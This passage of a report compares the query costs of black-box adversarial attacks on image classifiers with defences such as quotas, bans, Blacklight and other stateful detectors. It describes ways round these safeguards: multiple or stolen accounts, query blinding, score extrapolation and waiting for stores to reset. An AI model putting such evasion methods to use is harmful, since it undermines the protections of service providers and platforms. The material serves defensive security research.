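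| Label only | untargeted | DPAttack | ResNet-50, L-infinity 0.05 | median 39; 100% within 5,000 | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Label only | untargeted | DPAttack | ResNet-50, L2 5 | median 477; 63.5% within 5,000 | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Label only | untargeted | DPAttack | Google's live service, L-infinity 0.05 | median 21; 100% | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
| Label only | targeted | GuidedRay | DenseNet-121, L-infinity 0.2 | 40.2% within 5,000 | Yuan and colleagues, 2026 |

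## Limits on the number of queries: quotas, prices and account bans

A company that sells image classification already counts its customers' queries to bill them, so it can easily limit the number of queries too. A limit can stop an attack only if it is lower than the number of queries the attack needs, which ranges from a few dozen to more than a million per picture.

### How a rate limit works

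A rate limit caps how many queries an account may send in a given time. Many services enforce one with a token bucket. The service keeps a bucket for each account and adds tokens to it at a fixed rate until it is full. Each query uses one token, and the service refuses any query that arrives when the bucket is empty.

Suppose the bucket holds 100 tokens and refills at 5 per second:

| Time | Tokens available | Queries sent | Accepted | Refused | Tokens left |
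|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 s | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 s | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 60 s | 100 (full) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The bucket's size limits the largest burst, and its refill rate limits the average rate over time. An account that starts with a full bucket can send at most 100 + 5t queries in t seconds. An attacker who needs 10,000 queries can send 100 at once and the rest over the next 33 minutes. The bucket doesn't limit the total number of queries, and an account could send up to 432,100 in a day.

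Services combine several kinds of limit, most of which they introduced to manage load and billing:

- A limit per second or per minute protects the servers from a sudden rush. It slows an attack down.
- A limit per day or per month keeps a customer's total use predictable. It can stretch a long attack over weeks.
- A limit per account shares capacity among customers. It has little effect on someone with many accounts.
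- A price per query pays for the computing. It makes long attacks expensive, but honest customers pay the same price.

Google Cloud, for example, gives fairness and fewer spikes in demand as the reasons for its quotas.

### Published quotas and prices

In August 2026, Google's Cloud Vision service allowed 1,800 label detections per minute, an average of 30 per second. The quota applies to a project, the unit in which a customer groups its work, and covers every application and IP address that uses the project. A request can contain up to 16 images, but each image counts separately toward the quota. Calls over the quota fail. The only daily limit that Google Cloud lists is 300 batch requests for Product Search, a separate function. Customers can ask for a higher quota if they give a reason.

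Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a similar service called Rekognition. The default limits in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* range from 5 to 100 images per second per account, depending on the operation and the data centre's region. The highest limits apply in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland. AWS raises limits on request.

According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, label detection costs $0.001 per image for the first million images in a month. The price then falls in steps, to $0.00025 per image beyond 35 million. New accounts can analyse 1,000 images a month for free during their first year, and customers who joined after mid-July 2025 can receive up to $200 in credit. For Google's competing service, the *Amazon Rekognition Pricing Overview* on the software review site G2 lists 1,000 free units a month and $300 in credit for new customers, but no price per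 unit. A unit is one function applied to one image.

The table shows how long three query budgets would take at these limits, and what they would cost on Rekognition before any free allowance:

| Queries | Rekognition, 5 per second | Cloud Vision, 30 per second | Rekognition, 100 per second | Cost on Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 min 40 s | 17 s | 5 s | $0.50 |
| 10,000 | 33 min | 5 min 33 s | 1 min 40 s | $10 |
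| 1,000,000 | 2.3 days | 9.3 hours | 2.8 hours | $1,000 |

The middle row shows the usual query budget for an untargeted attack on one ImageNet image. At the default quotas, sending that many queries takes at most about half an hour and costs ten dollars.

Some attacks would take longer than the times in the table because they can't use the whole quota. In SimBA and Square Attack, each query depends on the answer to the one before. If an answer takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, an attack on one picture can make only 5 queries per second, even where the service allows 100. NES and HopSkipJump can send dozens of queries together because they choose a set of random directions in advance. An attacker with many pictures can also use the full quota by attacking them all at the same time.

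Price matters most for the oldest and least efficient methods. At 1.2 million queries, the full Boundary Attack would cost $1,160 per picture on Rekognition. An attack that made a hundred full estimates of the gradient, one pixel value at a time, would need more than 53 million queries and cost about $27,000, even with the volume discount. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr note in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) that the cost of queries limited earlier tests of the Boundary Attack and QEBA on commercial systems to three to five pictures.

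DPAttack, one of the cheapest attacks, needs a median of 39 queries on ResNet-50, which would cost about four cents at Rekognition's price. If a commercial service were equally easy to fool, the free 1,000 images a month would be enough to attack about 25 pictures, and the $200 credit would cover about 5,000 more.

### What a lower cap would do

A service could set a much lower limit than these. The next table assumes a cap of 1,000 queries per day on a single account and uses the query counts from the original papers:

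| Attack | Goal | Queries per picture | Progress at 1,000 queries per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack, labels only | untargeted | 39 | about 25 pictures a day |
| Square Attack, scores | untargeted | 73 | about 13 pictures a day |
| NES, all scores | targeted | 11,550 | 12 days per picture |
| NES, top class and its probability | targeted | 49,624 | 50 days per picture |
| Boundary Attack, labels only | untargeted | 1,200,000 | 3.3 years per picture |

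This cap would stop the full Boundary Attack in practice. It would slow targeted NES to weeks, which may be enough protection if the attacker is in a hurry or has many pictures to alter. It would hardly affect the two attacks that need the fewest queries. The Boundary Attack also becomes feasible if the attacker accepts a larger perturbation, since about 10,000 queries, or ten days at this rate, can produce a change that is hard to see.

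The cap would have to be around 20 queries or fewer to stop DPAttack, because the attack needed a median of 21 on Google's live service. It would also have to apply over the account's whole lifetime rather than per day, because an attacker can save the best image so far and continue from it the next day.

Few business customers could work under such a limit. AWS's pricing examples for label detection describe customers who analyse between 1 million and 40 million images a month. A customer with 2.5 million a month sends about 83,000 a day, so a daily cap of 1,000 would cover 1.2% of its needs and a cap of 20 would cover 0.02%. Some customers find even the current quotas too low. An AWS machine learning blog post describes how a large event can push traffic above the regional limit, and suggests spreading the queries over several regions, which an attacker could also do.

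Very low caps are more practical where honest users make few queries. A phone with face unlock can require a passcode after a few failures, because its owner rarely fails many times in a row. For a business service, a cap on queries about the same picture would disrupt honest users less than a cap on all queries, but the service would have to detect that the attacker's queries are altered copies of one picture.

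### Refusals, suspensions and identity checks

A service also needs a denial policy, which determines when it refuses a query or closes an account. The mildest policy is to refuse a single query, which does little to stop an attacker. If the query was over the quota, the attacker waits and sends it again. If a content filter blocked the picture, the refusal reveals how the filter classified it, which is all the information a label-only attack needs.

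Suspending an account disrupts an attack more than refusing a query does, because the attacker has to get a new account. But the attack can then resume where it stopped, since its progress is stored on the attacker's computer. A suspension also harms an honest customer much more than a refused query does, especially if the customer's own product depends on the service.

A service can make new accounts harder to get by requiring a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. It can also use these details to link accounts that belong to the same person. Such identity checks deter some honest newcomers, and people with stolen or borrowed identities can still pass them. A service can also withhold access by default. Google Cloud sets the default quota for celebrity recognition at zero, so a project can't use that function unless Google raises the quota.

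Every per-account limit is weaker when accounts are cheaper. If an account costs *a* dollars and allows *k* queries before it reaches a lifetime cap or a ban, an attack of *Q* queries needs *Q*/*k* accounts, rounded up. The limit therefore adds about *a*/*k* dollars to the price of each query. For example, an attack of 1,000 queries against a limit of 20 per account needs 50 accounts, which would cost $5 at 10 cents each and $1,000 at $20 each (both prices are invented). When accounts are nearly free, even a very low limit adds little to the cost. Cheap accounts also weaken daily limits, because 50 accounts used in parallel have 50 times the daily allowance of one.

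Quotas per project have a similar weakness. On Google Cloud, use in one project does not count against the quota of another, so the protection depends on how many projects a customer can open, which Google can limit with a separate quota.

An attacker who uses a stolen account also avoids paying for queries. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2024 case in which criminals used stolen credentials to reach language models on cloud services. Sysdig, the security company that discovered the scheme, estimated that misuse of a single model could cost up to $46,000 a day. Stolen credentials would work the same way against a paid image classifier, although this case did not involve one.

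### When some queries cost more than others

Prices and quotas treat all queries alike. A social network that bans nudity does not. If a user uploads a picture that passes the filter, the picture simply appears on the site. If the filter catches it, the network may restrict the account or close it. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the classifier assigns it to a forbidden class, and they write the attacker's cost as:

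cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, and Q_flagged is the number that are flagged. Every query has a base cost c₀, and a flagged query costs an additional c_flagged. The base cost is usually low on platforms like Facebook, where users can upload 1,000 images to an album at once (Debenedetti et al.). If flagged queries lead to bans, c_flagged is much larger than c₀, so Q_flagged matters more than Q_total.

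In untargeted tests of five label-only attacks on ResNet-50, between 50% and 84% of each attack's queries were flagged, meaning that the network returned the original class. RayS made 328 queries, and 244 of them were flagged.

About half of the probes should land on the forbidden side, since a random probe from the decision boundary is about equally likely to land on either side. The attacker can't simply avoid the forbidden side, because the purpose of the probes is to locate it.

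These counts make bans look much more effective than prices. At Rekognition's price, 328 queries would cost 33 cents. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes a platform that suspends an account after about 5 to 10 flagged posts. With 244 flagged queries, RayS would need 25 accounts if each allowed 10 flagged posts, and 49 if each allowed 5. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that flagged queries can trigger rate limits, block lists and human review, and argues that even a few hundred are enough to alert the defenders.

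An attacker who tries to avoid flagged queries may have to make many more unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* criticises earlier attacks of this kind for making millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. To see why this matters, suppose that every query costs $0.001, an account costs $2, and the platform closes an account after 10 flagged queries. Each flagged query then costs an additional $0.20:

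| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Base cost | Cost of flagged queries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS, measured counts | 328 | 244 | $0.33 | $48.80 | $49.13 |
| Invented attack that avoids flagged queries | 2,000,000 | 100 | $2,000 | $20 | $2,020 |

The second attack loses fewer accounts but costs about 41 times as much overall. It would be cheaper only if each flagged query cost more than about $13.90.

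*Rewriting the Budget* also claims that Debenedetti and colleagues overlooked the cost of unflagged queries. This is only partly fair. Their formula includes that cost, c₀, and they recommend that researchers report both counts, but they set c₀ to zero for much of their analysis.

Strict bans also affect honest users, because detectors wrongly flag some honest queries. The share they flag is called the false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, a person who uploads 1,000 harmless holiday pictures would have about 10 flagged, enough to lose the account under the policy just described. At 0.1%, about one would be flagged. A platform can reduce the damage by having a person review each case before it closes an account, but that costs money and gives the attacker more time.

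Flagged queries also carry no extra penalty where the flagged picture does not break any rule. Debenedetti and colleagues tested RayS on a commercial nudity detector that charged the same for every query, because its customers are expected to send it nude pictures for checking. Similarly, a customer who asks Cloud Vision to label a cat breaks no rule, whichever label comes back. Bans for flagged content therefore protect platforms that use a classifier to enforce their rules, but not companies that sell classification as a service. If a platform buys its filter from such a company, an attacker could avoid the platform's bans by querying the company's service directly.

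### What official guidance recommends

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, includes query limits among the countermeasures in ATLAS. In late 2024 its entire advice was: "Limit the total number and rate of queries a user can perform." CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces this sentence in its copy, *mitre atlas course of action*.

MITRE added much more detail to this entry in July 2026. It now recommends that services set limits for each user, access key, customer organisation or device, and combine short-term limits on rate, bursts and simultaneous requests with longer-term quotas. It also recommends watching for people who evade the limits by spreading out their requests, switching accounts or using stolen credentials. MITRE warns that query limits may not stop attacks that need few requests, or attacks on an offline model such as a surrogate. DPAttack's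 query counts fit the first warning. The entry cites no studies and gives no measurements of how well query limits work.

In its 2025 taxonomy, which it describes as voluntary guidance, NIST emphasizes defences other than query limits. Its overview of attacks that make a classifier err names three defences as the most promising: adversarial training, certified techniques such as randomized smoothing (which bases the prediction on noisy copies of the input), and formal verification (which uses mathematical methods to check the classifier's output).

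NIST notes that adversarial training and randomized smoothing can reduce accuracy, and that formal verification takes a lot of computation. Its overview does not list query limits with these defenses and gives no evidence of the limits' effect.

A query limit can be more effective when the classifier is robust. With at most 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded about half as often against an adversarially trained network as against an ordinary one, though the two networks also differed in design.

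NIST also warns that researchers have often tested defences against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks later broke those defences. It recommends testing against attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it. Such a test of a query limit would include an attacker who waits for the quota to refill, spreads queries over several accounts, and chooses an attack that needs few queries.

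## Refusing queries that resemble earlier ones

To cap the number of queries about one picture, a service has to recognise altered copies of it. It can do this because query attacks send long runs of nearly identical images, which honest users rarely do. NES and HopSkipJump send dozens or hundreds of them at every step. In *Blacklight* (USENIX Security 2022), Li, Shan and colleagues ran eight attacks on an ImageNet classifier. The average L2 distance between consecutive queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two benign images.

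A stateful detector stores earlier queries and compares each new one with them, so it can detect a series of similar queries that a service judging each query alone would miss. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe the usual parts: a store of past queries, a method for turning each image into a short code, and a threshold for how similar two codes may be. If a new query is too similar to stored ones, the service refuses it or closes the account. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but flags more queries from honest users.

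### The 2019 detector: distance to fifty neighbours

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed what they believe was the first detector to use the history of queries against this kind of attack. It handles each query as follows:

1. Use a neural network, the similarity encoder, to turn the image into a list of 256 numbers.
2. Measure the L2 distance from this code to the code of every stored query from the same account.
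3. Average the distances to the 50 nearest codes.
4. If the average is below a threshold, close the account and clear its stored codes. Otherwise, store the new code.

Comparing raw pixels would be simpler, but an attacker could easily evade it by shifting a picture sideways, which changes most of its pixel values without changing what it shows. Storing whole pictures would also take more space and create a privacy risk.

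The researchers trained the encoder on two kinds of pairs. One kind was a picture and an altered copy of it, for example rotated, shifted or brightened. The other was two different pictures. Training minimised this loss:

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the codes of a picture and its altered copy, and e₃ and e₄ are the codes of two different pictures. The first term pulls e₁ and e₂ together, and the second pushes e₃ and e₄ apart until their distance reaches m, which the researchers set to √10, or about 3.2.

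In the toy example below, the detector averages over 3 neighbours instead of 50 and flags any average below 1. All the numbers are invented.

| New query | Distances to the 3 nearest codes | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New holiday picture | 6.0, 6.6, 7.2 | 6.6 | accept |
| Second upload of an old picture | 0, 6.3, 6.9 | 4.4 | accept |
| Fourth noisy copy in an attack | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | flag |

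Because of the averaging, an honest user can send the same picture twice without losing the account.

The researchers set the threshold for a target false positive rate of 0.1%. If all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images arrived as queries in random order, the detector would flag about 50 of them. They say that a real service might need a lower rate. The rate on a random stream of CIFAR-10 images is also weak evidence of the rate for customers whose pictures are naturally alike.

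At a fixed false positive rate, a larger number of neighbours, k, allows a higher threshold, which forces an attacker to spread the queries further apart. But the detector can't flag anything until it has stored k queries, so a larger k also gives the attacker more answers. The researchers chose 50 because the threshold rose steeply up to about that point and then levelled off.

### How the 2019 detector performed

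Chen and colleagues tested the detector on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. After each detection, the attacker switched to a new account, so the number of detections equals the number of accounts lost. The table includes attackers who tried to evade the detector. All the attacks except the last are targeted, and the means cover only successful attacks.

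| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES with random brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| NES with an auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Boundary Attack with an auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |
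| Attack through a local surrogate | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

The unmodified attacks lasted 51 queries per account, the fewest possible. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that a detector of this type can flag at most one query in every k + 1, because it has to refill its store after each detection. At the invented account prices used earlier, the 288 accounts for one Boundary Attack would cost $28.80 at 10 cents each or $5,760 at $20 each.

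This 50-query delay matters more now than in 2019. DPAttack's median on ResNet-50 is 39 queries, so at least half of its successful attacks would finish before the detector could flag anything.

The modified attacks use query blinding, in which the attacker disguises each query in a way that should leave its label unchanged. Random brightness changes did not hide the attack at all, since the detector still flagged every 51st query. Detections fell from 6,377 to 264 because this version of NES estimated each score from 2 labels instead of 50 and so needed far fewer queries.

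The auto-encoder hid the attack better. This neural network redraws a picture so that the versions are far apart but keep the same label. NES with the auto-encoder still lost 97 accounts per adversarial example. A detector based on raw pixel distances would have caught it only 12 times, which suggests that the detector's encoder is worth the extra resources.

These results apply only to services that return labels. The researchers found a way round the detector when the service returns scores. Instead of querying the picture x itself, the attacker picks a random direction r and queries two points far out along it, at distances d and d + η. If the score changes at a steady rate along the line, the score at x is:

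F(x) ≈ F(x + d·r) + (d/η)·[F(x + d·r) − F(x + (d + η)·r)]

Suppose the score for "cat" is 0.600 at a distance of 2 from the cat picture and 0.595 at a distance of 2.1. Extrapolating back 20 steps of 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.600 + 20 × 0.005 = 0.70 for the picture itself. The two queries are close to each other but far from the pairs sent in other directions, so the average distance to 50 neighbours can stay high. The researchers report that NES succeeded against their detector with this trick.

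The detector can also miss transfer attacks, because they may send only one picture. Chen and colleagues suggest combining the detector with adversarial training on examples made for several other networks. In their test, this cut the success rate of a simple transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4% but raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### Blacklight: counting matching hashes

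Li and colleagues wanted a detector that could compare each query with those from every account, without slowing down as the store grows. Blacklight does this with hashes. A hash function turns any piece of data into a number that looks random. The same data always gives the same number, but even a tiny change gives a completely different one. The service processes each query in four steps:

1. Sort the pixel values into coarse bins, so that small changes usually disappear. This is called quantisation.
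2. Write the binned values as one long row, slide a window along it one value at a time, and hash the contents of each window.
3. Keep the 50 largest hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. Count how many of these hashes each stored fingerprint shares. If any stored fingerprint shares more than 25, flag the query.

For a pixel value v between 0 and 255, the bin number is:

Q(v) = ⌊((v + s) mod 255) / 50⌋

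The brackets mean rounding down. The number s is a secret random offset, called a salt, which differs from one pixel value to the next. The salt prevents an attacker from working out where the bins begin and end. The service uses the binned picture only for detection, and the classifier receives the original.

The example below uses a row of eight pixel values, bins 50 levels wide, no salt and invented hashes. Each window covers three values, and the fingerprint consists of the three largest hashes. The service flags a query if its fingerprint shares at least two hashes with an earlier one.

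| | Attacker's first query | Attacker's second query | Honest query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 12, 60, 130, 135, 210, 90, 30, 148 | 15, 57, 133, 132, 213, 87, 33, 151 | 200, 190, 20, 75, 80, 160, 240, 110 |
| Bins | 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 1, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 1, 0, 3 | 4, 3, 0, 1, 1, 3, 4, 2 |
| Windows | 012, 122, 224, 241, 410, 102 | 012, 122, 224, 241, 410, 103 | 430, 301, 011, 113, 134, 342 |
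| Hashes | 37, 81, 15, 94, 62, 70 | 37, 81, 15, 94, 62, 28 | 52, 19, 88, 43, 76, 11 |
| Fingerprint | 94, 81, 70 | 94, 81, 62 | 88, 76, 52 |
| Matches with the first query | – | 2 (flag) | 0 (accept) |

The attacker changed all eight values by 3 levels, but only the last value moved to another bin, so five of the six windows kept their hashes. Two of those hashes were in both fingerprints. Without the bins, every window would have changed and no hash would have matched.

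A real fingerprint is a much smaller sample of the picture. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a window covers 20 of them, which gives 3,053 hashes. If the service kept 50 hashes at random from each query, two identical pictures would have fewer than one in common on average. Keeping the 50 largest instead ensures that similar pictures keep mostly the same hashes. The attacker can't predict which parts of the picture these hashes will come from.

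A simple estimate shows how small a change must be for Blacklight to notice the resemblance. Suppose every value changes by c levels. If the values are spread evenly within the bins, each one moves to another bin with probability c/50. A window of w values keeps its hash only if none of them moves, which happens with probability about (1 − c/50)ʷ. For CIFAR-10 and a change of 1 level, this is 0.98²⁰ = 0.67, so about 33 of the 50 hashes should match. For a change of 5 levels, only about 6 should match. The limit of 25 matches corresponds to a change of about 1.7 levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet, where the windows cover 50 values. The noise in NES is typically 0.001, or a quarter of a level, well below both of these changes.

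### Blacklight's results against eight attacks

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran only targeted attacks, each on 1,000 pictures per dataset (500 for ImageNet), with up to 100,000 queries per picture.

Two of the eight attacks used scores: a version of NES, and ECO, which searches over combinations of changes without estimating a gradient. The other six, which used only labels, were another version of NES, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, QEBA, SurFree (which searches along the decision boundary without estimating a gradient) and Policy-Driven (which trains a small network to choose the search directions).

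Blacklight detected every run of every attack on all four datasets. When the service refused each flagged query, no attack succeeded. The ImageNet results were as follows:

| Attack | Success rate without Blacklight | Mean queries without Blacklight | Mean queries to first detection | Share of queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 99% | 11,201 | 2 | 99.4% |
| ECO, scores | 93% | 11,304 | 2 | 99.6% |
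| NES, labels | 20% | 63,492 | 2 | 98.2% |
| Boundary Attack | 74% | 67,356 | 42 | 95.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% |
| QEBA | 100% | 10,293 | 6 | 98.3% |
| SurFree | 100% | 8,783 | 7 | 97.6% |
| Policy-Driven | 100% | 10,368 | 8 | 99.1% |

The results on the other datasets were similar, except that Blacklight flagged only about 64% of the Boundary Attack's queries. Li and colleagues explain that this attack approaches the original picture slowly, so its queries take longer to become very similar.

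The perturbation budget was 0.05 per value, measured as either the largest change or the root mean square change, except in L-infinity attacks on digits, where it was 0.1. On ImageNet, a root mean square of 0.05 corresponds to an L2 norm of 19.4, nearly four times the usual 5.

The test did not include untargeted attacks or Square Attack, which need the fewest queries. To imitate faster attacks, the researchers took evenly spaced queries from the records of five slower ones. When they kept 50 queries per attack, Blacklight detected four of the attacks every time and the Boundary Attack 89% of the time. When they kept 10, the detection rates ranged from 31% for label-only NES to 100% for ECO. This evidence is only indirect, because a real attack designed for 50 queries may space them quite differently.

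Blacklight was also tested against attackers who know how it works. Some added noise to each query, or shifted, rotated or zoomed it. These changes made some of the attacks fail, and Blacklight detected all the rest. A more careful attacker first sends pairs of slightly different pictures to find out which differences lead to a refusal. This reveals the bins and the window length. The attacker can then change at least one value in every window by enough to alter all the hashes. This attacker succeeded on up to 25% of pictures when Blacklight ran without the salt, and on none with it.

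Even an attacker who knew the bin width and window length failed. The altered queries escaped detection, but the changes were so large that the answers no longer helped locate the decision boundary. This result depends on the particular attacks the researchers tried, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that at least one label-only attack can now bypass Blacklight.

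Larger perturbation budgets also weakened the detector. On CIFAR-10, with a root mean square budget of 0.15, it detected 55% of HopSkipJump runs and 75% of Boundary Attack runs. Requiring more than 15 matches instead of 25 raised these rates to 80% and 100%, but also raised the false positive rate to 0.74%.

### False positives, storage and speed

The false positive rate depends on how similar the honest pictures are:

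| Honest pictures | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Pictures from the four datasets | below 0.1% |
| 1 million ImageNet training images | 0.37% |
| 80,000 Flickr photographs found with one keyword, for each of 20 keywords | 0.37% on average, from 0.03% ("fly") to 1.01% ("snail") |
| About 554,000 frames from YouTube videos of faces | 1.74% |

Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the Flickr photographs and video frames. A real service would receive many duplicates, since people often upload the same popular picture. It could answer these with the result it stored for the first copy, which would give an attacker no new information.

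Dhash, an ordinary method for finding similar images, flagged more than 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames. Such methods are meant to recognise a picture even after heavy editing, so they treat different pictures of the same scene as copies.

A fingerprint of 50 hashes takes up 1.6 kilobytes, and a store of 1 million queries takes about 2 gigabytes. To find matches quickly, the service keeps an index that lists the earlier queries containing each hash. For a new query, it looks up the 50 hashes and finds the earlier query that shares the most of them. The lookup time hardly changes as the store grows.

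On a desktop computer with 1 million stored CIFAR-10 queries, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds per query, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classifier. On a graphics processor, it took 0.4 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 20 milliseconds for ImageNet. The 2019 detector took 12 seconds per query with all 1 million queries in one store. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2019 detector because its designers intended it to search only one account's history, and a faster neighbour search might narrow the gap.

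### PRADA and PIHA

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) detects attempts to copy a model by training a surrogate on its answers. For each customer, it records the distance from every new query to the nearest earlier one with the same predicted class. It then tests whether these distances follow a normal distribution, as they roughly do for honest customers. The surrogate-training attack of Papernot and colleagues fails this test because it makes each new image by moving an old one a fixed distance. PRADA needs more than 100 distances to run the test, and it detected this attack after 120 queries on handwritten digits and 430 on traffic signs. An attacker can hide the pattern with extra queries at suitable distances, but Juuti and colleagues estimate that this would take at least 3 to 10 extra queries for each useful one. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is much less sensitive to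 attackers who copy a model using ordinary photographs from another collection.

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) uses a perceptual hash, which stays similar when a picture changes only slightly. According to Hooda and colleagues, PIHA blurs the picture, keeps only its hue, and adds up the values in blocks of 7 × 7 pixels. It then records how each block compares with its neighbours. Changes that affect only brightness or colour strength should therefore have little effect on the hash.

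### Account memory or shared memory

The 2019 detector and Blacklight make different choices about whose queries to compare, what to do after a match and how long to keep records:

| | 2019 detector | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Queries compared | those from the same account | those from all accounts |
| Response to a match | close the account | refuse the query |
| Records kept | for a fixed time, or up to a fixed number | until the service clears the whole store, for example every day or two |
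| Storage per query | about 0.5 kilobytes | 1.6 kilobytes |

An attacker can evade a detector that stores queries separately for each account by opening new accounts, which also defeats a per-account quota. In an example from Li and colleagues, an attacker sent 328 queries to a classifier protected by the 2019 detector and switched accounts after every ban. The detector blocked 6 queries, and the other 322 answers were enough to complete the attack. Across the eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the 2019 detector blocked between 1.0% and 2.1% of queries and PRADA blocked less than 1%. Neither reduced any attack's success rate. An attacker could also avoid bans by sending 30 queries from each account.

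If the service keeps the fingerprints from all accounts in one shared store, an attacker gains nothing by switching to a new account. For example, NES needs the scores of both x + σu and x − σu to measure a slope. The service answers the first query but refuses the second because the two pictures are almost identical, and it would do the same if the second came from another account. Unlike a refusal by a content filter, this refusal doesn't reveal how the classifier would have labelled the picture.

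Refusing similar queries works only if the detector catches nearly all of the attack's queries. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed an average of 1,205 queries, and Blacklight flagged 97.1% of its queries. At that rate, the attacker would get only about 35 answers from 1,205 attempts. On the same dataset, the Boundary Attack got answers to about a third of its queries but failed even with 1 million queries. Most of the answers probably came early in the attack, when its queries were far apart, while the detector blocked the small steps needed to finish.

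With shared memory, the service may refuse an honest customer's query because it resembles one that someone else sent. For example, two newspapers might upload slightly different copies of the same press photograph, and the service could refuse the second. Someone could also send copies of a picture in advance to stop others from getting it classified.

### Bans or refusals

At the false positive rate for video frames, the service would refuse about 17 of every 1,000 queries from an honest customer. If it instead closed the account at the first match, the customer could send only about 57 frames on average before losing the account.

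Refusals are effective mainly when accounts share one store of past queries. If each account had its own store, the attacker would move to a new account after the first refusal and get another 50 answers.

One advantage of a ban is that the service can delay it. An immediate refusal reveals which picture matched, and the attackers in the Blacklight tests used this information to work out Blacklight's settings. Chen and colleagues suggest closing the account only after some further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the ban. In one version of this scheme, the delay gives the attacker at most 10% more answers.

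### How long to keep records

A service can't keep every query forever, so an attacker can wait for old ones to be deleted. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who uses one account and knows when the next query would trigger a detection. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 100 hours to avoid each detection. An attack that would otherwise cause 97 detections then takes 9,700 hours, or more than a year.

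If the service instead keeps only the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending 10,000 unrelated pictures. Doing this 97 times would cost about $1,500 at Google's price in 2019, compared with about $20 for the attack on an unprotected service.

Storage is cheap enough to keep a longer query history. The history of a customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would take up about 5.5 gigabytes, which the researchers priced at 14 cents a month.

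An attacker facing Blacklight can stop at each refusal and continue after the service clears its store. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump succeeded this way after an average of 1,092 resets, which would take about three years if the service cleared its store daily, or about 45 days if it did so hourly. The other four attacks in this test needed between 2,285 and 65,837 resets.

Li and colleagues consider such delays impractical for an attacker, but each delay applies to only one picture. Fingerprints of different pictures rarely match, so an attacker could work on many pictures during the same three years. The wait would also be much shorter for an attack that needs few answers. Even if DPAttack got only one answer a day, at least half of its successful attacks would take less than six weeks.

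## How reliable similarity detection is

Feng, Hooda and colleagues showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) that attackers who adapt to the detector can succeed against Blacklight and similar systems. Li and colleagues had earlier described Blacklight as robust to a range of adaptive countermeasures. A service can respond to adaptive attacks by also flagging queries that are less alike, but this produces more false positives.

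### The trade-off between detection and false positives

Hooda and colleagues express this trade-off mathematically. In their notation, H(x) is the code of a picture x, and the detector flags a query whose code lies within a distance τ of a stored one. The attacker queries x and then noisy copies x + δ, where each entry of δ is normal noise with standard deviation β. The two rates are:

detection rate = P[‖H(x) − H(x + δ)‖ ≤ τ]

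false positive rate = P[‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ τ]

Here x₁ and x₂ are two unrelated honest pictures. Raising τ makes both conditions easier to meet, so neither rate can fall.

The paper starts with a toy detector that rounds every value to the nearest whole number and flags exact matches. Honest pictures form well-separated clusters around the whole numbers, which is the best case for the defender. For a "picture" with a single value and a false positive rate α, the limit is:

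detection rate ≤ 1 − 2·(1 − Φ(0.5/β))·(1 − α)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. When α is 0.1%, the detector can catch at most 95% of noisy copies if β is 0.25, 68% if β is 0.5, and 38% if β is 1.

For real encoders, Hooda and colleagues assume that the distance between two codes is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the pictures. Let M be the average distance between two honest pictures. The main result then takes three steps:

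1. The detector can catch a noisy copy only if ‖δ‖ ≤ τ/K_L.
2. By Markov's inequality, at most a share K_U·M/τ of honest pairs are further apart than τ/K_U. At least a share 1 − α must be, so τ ≤ K_U·M/(1 − α).
3. Combining the two gives: detection rate ≤ P[‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L)·M/(1 − α)].

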